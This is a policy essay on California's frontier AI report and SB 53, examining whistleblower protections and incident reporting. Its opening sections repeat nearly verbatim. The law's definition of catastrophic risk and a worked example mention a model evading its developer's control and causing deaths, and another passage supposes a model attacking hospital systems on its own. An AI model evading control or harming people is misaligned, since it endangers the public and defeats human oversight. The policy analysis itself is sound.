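# Whistleblower protection and adverse event reporting in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy

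## What was the California report, and how did it lead to a law?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sets out principles for governing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. A group of academics wrote it at the request of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and published the final version on 17 June 2025. Two of its recommendations are ways to get information that AI companies may not volunteer or may not have. One is whistleblower protection, a legal ban on retaliating against people, usually employees, who report wrongdoing or danger. The other is adverse event reporting, a system for collecting accounts of harm or malfunction after a model's release. Less than four months later, Newsom signed SB 53, a law that includes versions of both.

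### Who wrote the report, and why

The report grew out of Governor Newsom's September 2024 veto of SB 1047, which the California legislature had passed that year. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), it would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and submit to outside audits. It would also have created a state agency to oversee developers and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

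He asked three people for advice on that basis: Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of the computing college at the University of California, Berkeley; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank; and Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. They led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (the Working Group), with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie as lead writers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025) does not attribute any recommendation to a single leader, so the case for the two proposals is the group's as a whole.

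The group published a 41-page draft (SiliconANGLE, 2025) on 18 March 2025 and asked for comments. It received more than 60 submissions, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. In response to the comments, the final text gives some attention to protecting whistleblowers who are not employees. It also puts more weight on starting with a narrow definition of a reportable event, because too many reports could obscure the important ones. The group also added evidence of risk that had appeared since March.

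The report has no legal force. The group wrote that it did not argue "for or against any particular piece of legislation", which included the new bill Wiener already had before the legislature.

### Why the group wanted rules that produce evidence

Both proposals address what is called the "evidence dilemma". The Working Group took the problem and its name from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a survey by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. If a government acts early, its rules may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if it waits for strong evidence, AI capabilities may jump and leave no time to prevent the harm.

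The group responded to the uncertainty by favoring rules that mainly produce evidence, because these are useful whether the danger turns out to be small or large. The state will have imposed some paperwork if the danger is small, but it will find out sooner and know more about what to regulate if the danger is large.

The companies hold much of the existing evidence internally. The group cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public. They averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects once in use.

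The group calls its response "trust but verify." The state relies on developers' expertise about their own models, but it also creates ways for other people to check what the developers claim. Whistleblower protection helps employees reveal what a company knows and keeps to itself. The group's example was a release that skips steps in the company's own safety policy, which may be dangerous without breaking any law. Incident reporting can catch problems the company doesn't know about, since some harms appear only when people use a model in ways that nobody tested.

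A standing criticism of this approach is that information fixes nothing by itself. Some scholars use the term "transparency washing" for disclosure that replaces real change. Bommasani and colleagues accepted the premise but replied that public disclosure lets journalists, researchers and governments act on what they learn, and that a government should plan in advance how it will use the information. I think the second point is more important, because nothing will come of a report if no one has the authority or staff to follow it up.

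## What was the California report, and how did it lead to a law?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sets out principles for governing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. A group of academics wrote it at the request of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and published the final version on 17 June 2025. Two of its recommendations concern information that AI companies may not volunteer or may not have. One is whistleblower protection, a legal ban on retaliating against people, usually employees, who report wrongdoing or danger. The other is adverse event reporting, a system for collecting accounts of harm or malfunction after a model's release. Less than four months after the report was published, Newsom signed SB 53, a law that contains a version of both.

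### Who wrote the report, and why

The report grew out of Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024. The California legislature had passed the bill, by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, earlier that year. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut it down, and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a state agency to oversee them. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

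He asked three people for advice: Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of the computing college at the University of California, Berkeley; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank; and Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. They led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (the Working Group), with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie as lead writers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) doesn't credit any recommendation to a single leader, so the case for the two proposals should be attributed to the whole group.

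The group published a draft for comment on 18 March 2025, which the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025) reported was 41 pages long. It received more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. Among other changes made in response, the group added references to protecting whistleblowers who are not employees. It also put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition of a reportable event, because too many reports could make the important ones hard to find, and added evidence of risk that had appeared since March.

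The report has no legal force. The group wrote that it did not argue "for or against any particular piece of legislation", which included the new bill Wiener already had before the legislature.

### Why the group wanted rules that produce evidence

Both proposals respond to the "evidence dilemma", a problem the Working Group took from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a survey by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts early may make rules that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if it waits for strong evidence, AI capabilities may jump and leave no time to prevent the harm.

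The group responded to this uncertainty by favoring rules that generate evidence, which are useful whether the danger turns out to be large or small. Such rules help the state discover a large danger sooner and know more about what to regulate, and they impose only some paperwork if the danger is small.

The companies hold much of the existing evidence internally. The group cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public. They averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects once in use.

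The group calls its response "trust but verify." The state relies on developers' expertise about their own models but creates ways for other people to check their claims. Whistleblowers can reveal what a company knows and keeps to itself. The group's example was a release that skips steps in the company's own safety policy, which may be dangerous without breaking any law. Incident reports can catch harms the company does not know about, which whistleblower protection alone would miss. Some of these harms appear only when people use a model in ways that nobody tested.

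Critics of this approach have long argued that disclosing information does not fix problems by itself. Some scholars use the term "transparency washing" for disclosure that replaces real change. Bommasani and colleagues accepted that disclosure does not guarantee redress, but replied that it lets journalists, researchers and governments act on what they learn. They added that a government should plan in advance how it will use the information. This planning probably matters most, because a report changes very little if no one has the authority or staff to follow it up.

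### The tobacco and oil comparisons

The Working Group used the history of tobacco to explain why companies shouldn't simply be trusted. In 1954 an American Cancer Society study found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm in their own research but paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. The first regulation, in 1966, required one line on each pack saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Lawsuits brought out the companies' internal evidence and ended in a 1998 settlement, which cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

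The oil industry's story is similar. In 1968 researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and thought its concentration could realistically rise 25% by 2000. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. In 1980 the Institute published a booklet that played down climate risk, six months after an engineer had warned its internal task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

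Some commenters on the draft thought the comparison unfair because AI companies, unlike tobacco companies, publish safety reports, release some models for anyone to inspect, and invite outsiders to attack their systems in search of flaws. The group conceded much of this in a caveat, which said that it did not mean to suggest that AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil companies, and that many AI companies had called for transparency. It added that only time would show whether real accountability would match the public promises.

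The objection works well against a claim about a company's motives, but less well against a claim about its position, which is all the argument needs. A company with money at stake still chooses what to publish and can stop publishing.

A different weakness is that the tobacco and oil cases give less support to whistleblower protection and adverse event reporting than to the general need for a source of information besides the company. In the group's account, litigation brought the tobacco evidence to light, and the oil case showed that governments need independent risk assessment. Neither case, as the group describes it, involves a whistleblower or an incident-reporting system, so the two cases can't settle whether legal protection would get employees to speak up.

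### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 had already proposed whistleblower protection before June 2025. It would have barred developers from punishing employees who took safety concerns to the state.

Wiener started again in February 2025 with a much smaller bill, SB 53. It contained whistleblower protections for AI companies' staff and a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but no incident reporting. The Working Group's draft report came out a few weeks later, so the report cannot be the source of the whistleblower clause.

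On 9 July, three weeks after the final report, Senator Scott Wiener announced a large expansion of his AI bill. In the press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he said that the new provisions drew on the Working Group's recommendations. They would require the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 15 days. The bill kept its existing whistleblower protections.

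A week later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed further amendments, again citing the report. They included yearly outside audits starting in 2030, a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that posed an imminent threat, and a yearly anonymized summary of incident and whistleblower reports.

Amendments on 5 September then narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to a second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, dated 11 September. They dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and made some kinds of incident reportable only if they caused actual harm. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill, while the AI company Anthropic supported it. Winshell (2025), in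 *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. At least one change between July and September broadened the bill by lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as a catastrophe from more than 100 to more than 50.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

| | SB 53, February 2025 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
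|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, including contractors | Yes, employees only |
| Incident reporting | No | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| Written safety protocols | No | Yes | Yes, for large developers |
| Outside audits | No | Yearly from 2030, after committee amendments | No |

The report seems to have had more effect on SB 53's incident reporting rules than on its whistleblower protections. The whistleblower protections were already in the bill, but incident reporting was added only after the Working Group had recommended it. The report probably also made the bill harder for the governor to veto, since he had commissioned the advice.

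The group wrote that "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" were key instruments of transparency. The findings that open the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) repeat this sentence but omit third-party evaluations. Newsom's signing statement, quoted in Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), also borrows the report's phrase about a "blueprint" for well-balanced policies beyond California's borders.

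New York and Illinois have since followed California with their own frontier AI laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, covers all three states' laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi, Singer and Cuéllar (who has since joined Anthropic), credits California's SB 53 with inspiring the other two.

### Whom the law covers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as people or companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Large developers have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. The duty to report incidents and the ban on retaliation apply to every frontier developer.

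Both of those provisions lean on the law's definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
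- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes cyberattacks, however large, if a human directs the model, according to LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The law also excludes risks from information that people could already find in much the same form elsewhere.

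SB 53 uses training compute alone to decide who is subject to its incident reporting rules and ban on retaliation. In the report, Bommasani and colleagues advised against using compute this way, partly because it is a poor indicator of how people will use a model. They preferred to use it as a first filter.

It is also hard for outsiders to check which developers the law covers. As of 26 January 2026, LawAI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, of which only OpenAI was large. The true number is probably higher. Developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, but they do not have to include the computing power they used, so such counts depend on what companies choose to disclose. *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy, also lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as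 covered, but gives no computing figures to support this. An article on the legal news site JD Supra cites a projection of around 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

The Working Group anticipated this problem. It cited an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and warned that such rules can fail because few companies conclude that they are. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether the legislature should change the definitions.

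## Who should be protected for reporting AI risks, and whom does the law protect?

SB 53's ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, but it does not protect everyone who works for one. Protection depends on a worker's job, what they report and whom they tell. The Working Group had raised these questions in its report but left most of them open.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

The group started from an open letter of June 2024, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. The signers complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while the risks they feared were not yet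 illegal.

One signer, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked losing nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

The Working Group addressed the complaint about legal risks but not the one about contracts. In a footnote, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that they had deliberately left out non-disclosure agreements and enforcement, although they called both essential to designing a whistleblower policy. This is a large omission, because a right to report does little to protect someone who has signed it away or can't enforce it. SB 53 later addressed both.

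### What the Working Group recommended

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy uses the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which protects many federal employees, to set out the choices a legislature would face, including whom to cover. Most whistleblower laws cover all of an organization's employees, and the report treats whether to add others, such as contractors, as the central question for AI. Broader coverage could make companies more accountable, but it would also cost more because developers might need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements. The report does not choose between broader and narrower coverage.

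A legislature must also decide which reports to protect. Many existing laws focus on lawbreaking, and the group's main point was that this leaves out some dangerous conduct. For example, an employee who reported that the company had skipped steps in its own safety policy for a release might have no protection, because the release may not break any law.

The group therefore suggested that policymakers consider covering a broader range of activities. It pointed to "good faith" reporting in cybersecurity, where safe harbors protect outside testers who look for flaws. At AI companies, a good-faith standard would make protection depend more on the employee's honesty than on whether the company broke the law, but it would not settle how serious the reported danger has to be.

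The group mentioned a company's board and a designated government office as places to send reports, and wanted the process to be clear and secure. It cited the European Union's AI Act, which builds on the EU's general whistleblower directive and lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, a regulator that enforces the Act. A clear process can also protect companies' trade secrets.

The group said less about existing law. It noted that public employees generally have stronger protection than private ones, although private companies build most foundation models (general-purpose models, the most capable of which are called frontier models). It did not mention section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which already protected California employees who report violations of law.

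Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Whistleblower Protections Comments*, had pointed out this gap in the draft. They work on AI law at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) but wrote in a personal capacity. Their main objection was to the draft's safety-policy example, which referred to risky acts that "violate company policies". They feared a legislature might read this as a condition for protection. Such a condition would give companies a reason to write weak policies, because employees of a company that promised less would have fewer violations to report.

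They suggested following the 1989 Act, which protects someone who reasonably believes that a disclosure shows a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". They also asked for a government hotline or office to receive reports.

The final report kept the disputed wording and adopted neither suggestion. Bullock and Arnold seem right about the incentive, but the text is not as bad as they feared, because it mentions the breach of company policy as part of an example and then recommends broader protection. In any case, the legislature chose a test close to the one they proposed.

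### What SB 53 added to the Labor Code

The California Legislature put the new protections in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code. They protect a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, the serious events that developers must report to the state. A covered employee may report either of two things:

- a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk;
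- a violation of SB 53's rules on transparency and incident reporting.

In both cases the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" the claim, so an employee who is reasonably mistaken is still protected. The danger does not have to involve lawbreaking, which is the main advance on earlier California law. It can come from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the computing threshold that brings the company under the law.

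The employee may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. They may also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. The list leaves out journalists and the public. It also leaves out Cal OES, the emergency office that receives companies' incident reports, although older law protects employees who report a violation there. LawAI adds that "federal authority" is undefined and may not include members of Congress.

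A developer may not punish a covered employee for such a report, or use a policy or contract to prevent one. This addresses only part of the "Right to Warn" letter's complaint. A confidentiality agreement can no longer keep a covered employee from going to the Attorney General, but the new sections do not stop a company from using one to prevent a public warning, which Kokotajlo wanted to be free to give. The new sections also do not mention former employees.

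Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. Each month, the company must update the person who made a report on its investigation and any action it has taken. Each quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. LawAI considers these quarterly updates the channel's most important feature because they give the board an accurate view of employees' concerns. It also warns that companies could often work out who made a report, and that the law does not explicitly forbid them from trying.

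An employee who sues over retaliation must first show, by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), that the protected report was a contributing factor in a firing or other retaliatory action. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. Shifting the burden to the company helps the employee a great deal, because the company usually holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

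While the case continues, a court can issue a temporary order against the company if there is reasonable cause to believe it broke the law. The court must consider whether refusing the order would discourage other employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can recover attorney's fees.

### How section 1102.5 protects other employees

Section 1102.5 protects employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting a violation of law. They may report it to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The section does not protect reports of dangers that involve no violation of law.

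SB 53 kept this older section and made it much more useful at AI companies by turning some of their voluntary promises into legal duties. A large frontier developer must now comply with the safety framework it publishes or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This changes the Working Group's example, because a large developer that skips tests required by its published framework now breaks state law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it. The section also protects employees who report that the company made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or failed to report a critical safety incident.

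Bullock and Arnold's worry about incentives applies here in a different form, because a company that promises less in its framework has less to violate. The law requires large developers to have a framework that addresses ten subjects, but it does not prescribe particular standards for these disclosures, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. A company can also revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Covered employees can still report a catastrophic danger whatever the framework promises, but other employees depend much more on what the company chose to put in it.

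### A worked example

Suppose three people work on the same model at a large frontier developer. One is a safety researcher who assesses the risk of critical safety incidents, one is a product engineer with no such duties, and one is a contracted tester who is not legally an employee. All three make reports to the Attorney General, and each has good reason to believe what they report.

They might report that the company has breached its published safety framework, or they might report a danger that breaks no law, such as a model that could evade its developer's control and kill either 40 or 60 people in a single incident. In either case, the incident would cause no other serious injuries and less than $1 billion in damage. The table shows whether SB 53 or section 1102.5 protects each of them.

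| | Breach of published framework | Lawful danger to 40 people | Lawful danger to 60 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Yes, under both | No | Yes, under SB 53 |
| Product engineer | Yes, under section 1102.5 | No | No |
| Contracted tester | No | No | No |

The number of deaths matters only for the researcher, because a catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury. In practice this threshold is less sharp than it looks in the table, because an event that could kill 40 people might well seriously injure 11 more, which would be enough to meet it.

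The engineer is not protected for reporting a danger that breaks no law, however many people it might kill. But if the company has made a materially false statement about a danger to 60 people, the engineer, unlike the tester, is protected for reporting that statement as a violation of law.

### How strong are the criticisms?

The law's worst gap is probably its exclusion of contractors, who include some of the people most likely to discover a danger. LawAI points out that AI companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its flaws. SB 53 covered contractors until it was amended in September 2025.

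*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized the late amendments for narrowing eligibility. The San Francisco Public Press reported that Senator Wiener indicated at an event that November he could not recall key details of the changes.

The Working Group's point about cost is the best defense of excluding contractors. It is a reason not to give them access to the anonymous channel, but a weak reason to let companies retaliate against them, since a ban on retaliation doesn't require a new channel. LawAI suggests that some full-time contractors on long contracts could persuade a court that they are really employees, but few people would want to risk their livelihood on that argument.

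It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks the term could include only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks, or could include anyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident. *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), from the California legal publisher CEB, takes a broad view. In one of its examples, the law protects an engineer who notices that an AI system could overload a regional power grid. The news site CalMatters (2025) described the group more narrowly, as employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents.

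A court may have to decide who counts as a covered employee, which is little help to someone deciding now whether to speak up. The law requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights, and an individual written notice would be good evidence that the company considered the recipient covered. But a company can instead rely mainly on a notice posted in the workplace, which leaves most employees to guess whether they are covered.

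The 50-person threshold has drawn the most criticism. LawAI calls it unprecedented and contrasts it with New York's general whistleblower law, which covers significant harm to even one person. The harm must also come from a single incident, so an employee might have no protection for reporting a model that could kill hundreds of people in separate incidents over time.

A high threshold keeps the law focused on catastrophes, and the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a danger exceeds it. That standard is easy to meet for a danger like a pandemic, where any plausible estimate is far above 50 deaths. It is less helpful if a model might attack a hospital's computers on its own and nobody can say whether 30 or 300 people would die. If there were so many minor reports that serious ones might be missed, the state could decide which to read first without letting companies fire the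 people who send the others.

The law lets a covered employee report a danger before any harm occurs. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objected that a concern should not have to result in a critical safety incident before an employee can report it, but the law does not require this. The definition of such an incident helps determine whose job the law covers. Luskin also thought that requiring more than a good-faith belief departed from standard whistleblower law, but LawAI considers "reasonable cause" friendly to whistleblowers, and the 1989 Act also requires a reasonable belief.

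A smaller problem is that SB 53 requires only good faith to use the anonymous internal channel, but reasonable cause for protection from retaliation. An employee who reports an honest hunch through that channel could therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company discovers their identity and fires them. Most serious reports would probably meet both standards, but early suspicions may not, and those are the ones a company should most want to hear about internally.

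The fines for retaliation are small. LawAI notes that California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer. A lawsuit is a more serious threat because it can bring damages and a court order. Luskin objected that SB 53 does not spell out remedies such as back pay and punitive damages, and that it permits arbitration agreements. But SB 53 also lets employees use the remedies in other California laws, and Luskin acknowledged that employees in California can already sue over a firing that violates public policy.

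It is also unclear what the state will do with the reports. LawAI found no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene when a company has broken no law, and no federal authority with established jurisdiction over such risks. It also criticized the lack of confidentiality rules for reports made outside the company, although the Assembly committee's summary of the hotline law says that officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review.

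From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor a yearly anonymized summary of the reports the office has reviewed from covered employees. The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. The summary does not have to include reports from other employees, such as the engineer in the example, so it may undercount how often people at AI companies report risks.

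### Disputes in 2026

By early October 2026, nine months after the law took effect, nobody was publicly known to have used section 1107.1, the core of the new protections. People may have made confidential reports, which would not be visible. Several disputes over firings reached the press and give some idea of where the law could help.

Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her concerns were unrelated. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. SB 53's burden-of-proof rule addresses that problem, but only for reports on protected subjects. A child-safety concern would usually qualify only if it involved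 a catastrophic risk or a violation of law.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who now leads the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, sued xAI and its parent company SpaceX in June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says a company co-founder fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. SB 53 was not yet in force then, and Kim is suing for retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law. He argues in his complaint that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". That wording suits the older law, which requires an employee to connect a danger to a violation.

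OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, reported in early October 2026, is closer to the situation SB 53 was written for. The three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). They also said the firings would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, and OpenAI responded to that claim in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026).

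SB 53 could help them if they told a manager or the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the company's framework. If they could show that this report contributed to the firing, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway. Section 1107.1 would not protect them for taking the information to outsiders.

In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) argued that the case shows AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. SB 53 does little to change this, because even a successful report under the law informs the government, not the public.

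### The proposed federal law

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, proposed in May 2025, would fill several of these gaps. According to Luskin, it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a potential AI security vulnerability or violation in good faith. It sets no minimum for deaths or damage, so neither the contracted tester's status nor the figure of 40 deaths would rule out protection. It would also specify full remedies and void arbitration agreements. Federal protection was still a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to expand it.

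## How did the report want AI incidents to be reported, and which sectors did it copy?

The Working Group wanted adverse event reporting to catch harms that no whistleblower knows about. Section 4 of its report sets out the choices a legislature would face in creating such a system, the likely benefits and difficulties, and four principles, but it does not draft rules. The section draws heavily on aviation, medicine, vehicle safety and cybersecurity.

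The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a panel that advised the federal government, recommended adverse event reporting for AI in 2023. Bommasani and colleagues based their list of benefits on that recommendation and noted that some of them had also written it.

### The four choices

A legislature has to decide which events count as incidents, what information a report must contain, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. Suppose a company runs a health chatbot on a frontier model that it rents from a developer. A father asks how much fever medicine to give a small child, the chatbot recommends ten times the right dose, and the child spends two days in hospital.

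This event is reportable if the state asks about serious injuries, but not if it asks only about deaths. If the father had noticed the mistake in time, it would have been a near miss, which only some reporting systems collect.

A useful report would contain the question, the answer, the version of the model and the instructions the chatbot company had given it. These would include commercially sensitive details and a child's medical information, so the state would also have to decide what to keep confidential.

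Deciding who must report is the hardest part in this case. The report gives the example of a system in which developers must report and downstream users may. Under that system, the developer may never hear about the child, and the father, the hospital and the chatbot company would have no duty to report even though they all know more.

Whoever receives an incident report has to be able to use it. A state office could pass the report to the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which could act if the chatbot counts as a medical device. The office could also send an anonymized warning to other developers whose models might make the same mistake.

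In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues later added two more choices: how quickly to report, and what penalties or protections to attach. Three of the four researchers had worked on the California report.

### What the group expected to gain, and at what cost

The group expected the system to reveal harms nobody had predicted, because the state can ask about bad outcomes without listing their causes. Developers could then fix problems before they became expensive and learn about flaws their models share with others. Standard forms would help the government and companies spot patterns and get information to the right people quickly.

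The group also thought the system would be fairly cheap, since a company would bear a reporting cost only when something went wrong. This claim is the easiest to check, because the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has estimated the cost of a similar system. A 2022 law known as CIRCIA directs CISA to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious hacks. CISA (2024) estimated that its proposed rule would cost $2.6 billion from 2023 to 2033, with $1.2 billion falling on the federal government and $1.4 billion on industry. Bommasani and colleagues cited this estimate in writing that the system would cost CISA "billions" to run, which overstates the government's share.

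CISA's breakdown also suggests that companies pay even when they have no incident to report. The agency expected the rule to cover 316,244 organizations and produce 210,525 reports over the whole period, so at least a third of the organizations would never file one. Yet the largest cost to industry was learning what the rule required. An AI incident reporting system would cover far fewer companies, which would shrink this cost, but the state would still need to build and staff it.

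The group thought the benefits of CISA's system would probably far exceed the cost. The Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA* compares the $2.6 billion with estimated US cybercrime losses of more than $450 billion in 2024 alone. If losses continued at that rate, the rule would only need to prevent about one two-thousandth of them each year to pay for itself, although neither figure is evidence that reporting would prevent any losses.

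### The design the group recommended

The report describes three difficulties with incident reporting. The state has to define reportable events broadly enough to include unexpected ones but narrowly enough to keep the reports useful. It also needs people who can read and investigate the reports. Finally, many of those who should report incidents will not do so.

The report proposed to handle the problem of definition by starting with a narrow set of harms and widening it later. Some commenters had complained that the draft never precisely defined terms such as "adverse event", "incident" and "harm", and the final version still left the definitions to others.

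The group advised sharing reports with agencies that have relevant expertise and using those agencies' existing powers. A state would then not need a new AI regulator for every problem, and the reports might show where existing powers fall short. Several commenters doubted that California had the technical expertise to regulate AI. Gailmard and colleagues suggest getting help from universities, as the FDA has. RADAR, a partnership academics set up in 1998, found reactions to cancer drugs and blood thinners that clinical trials had missed.

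To get more reports, the group wanted to combine mandatory reporting by developers with voluntary reporting by users. It drew on *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting to give a more accurate picture of AI harms. The group also worried about "reporting fatigue", a point it added after the draft, and wanted to consolidate separate reporting efforts.

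The group also suggested that a developer might earn an exemption from mandatory reporting if it tested a model enough before release and published a summary of the results. This would reward testing, but it fits badly with the group's other suggestions because the main reason to collect reports is that testing misses things. Two weeks later, three contributors to the California report made the same argument in Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), warning that the most serious risks often emerge only after release. It would be better to reduce the paperwork for failures that a developer had already found and disclosed, while still requiring it to report failures it didn't expect.

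### What the group borrowed from each sector

Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 reporting systems, including most of those the group had used as models. The table combines their comparison with the group's account.

| System | Who must report | Who may report | Protection for reporters | Main lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Nobody | Pilots and other aviation staff | Liability shield and limited immunity from penalties | Protect people who report |
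| FAERS and MedWatch (drugs; MedWatch also covers devices) | Manufacturers | Health workers and patients | Liability shield for health workers who report voluntarily | Look for harms nobody listed |
| VAERS (vaccines) | Health workers, in some cases | Anyone | Liability shield for manufacturers and health workers | Expect underreporting |
| Vehicle defect reports | Manufacturers | Vehicle owners | Some reports are anonymous | Use existing powers |
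| Cyber incident reports under CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure operators, once the rule is final | Anyone affected by an incident | Liability protection for required reports | Combine both kinds of reporting |

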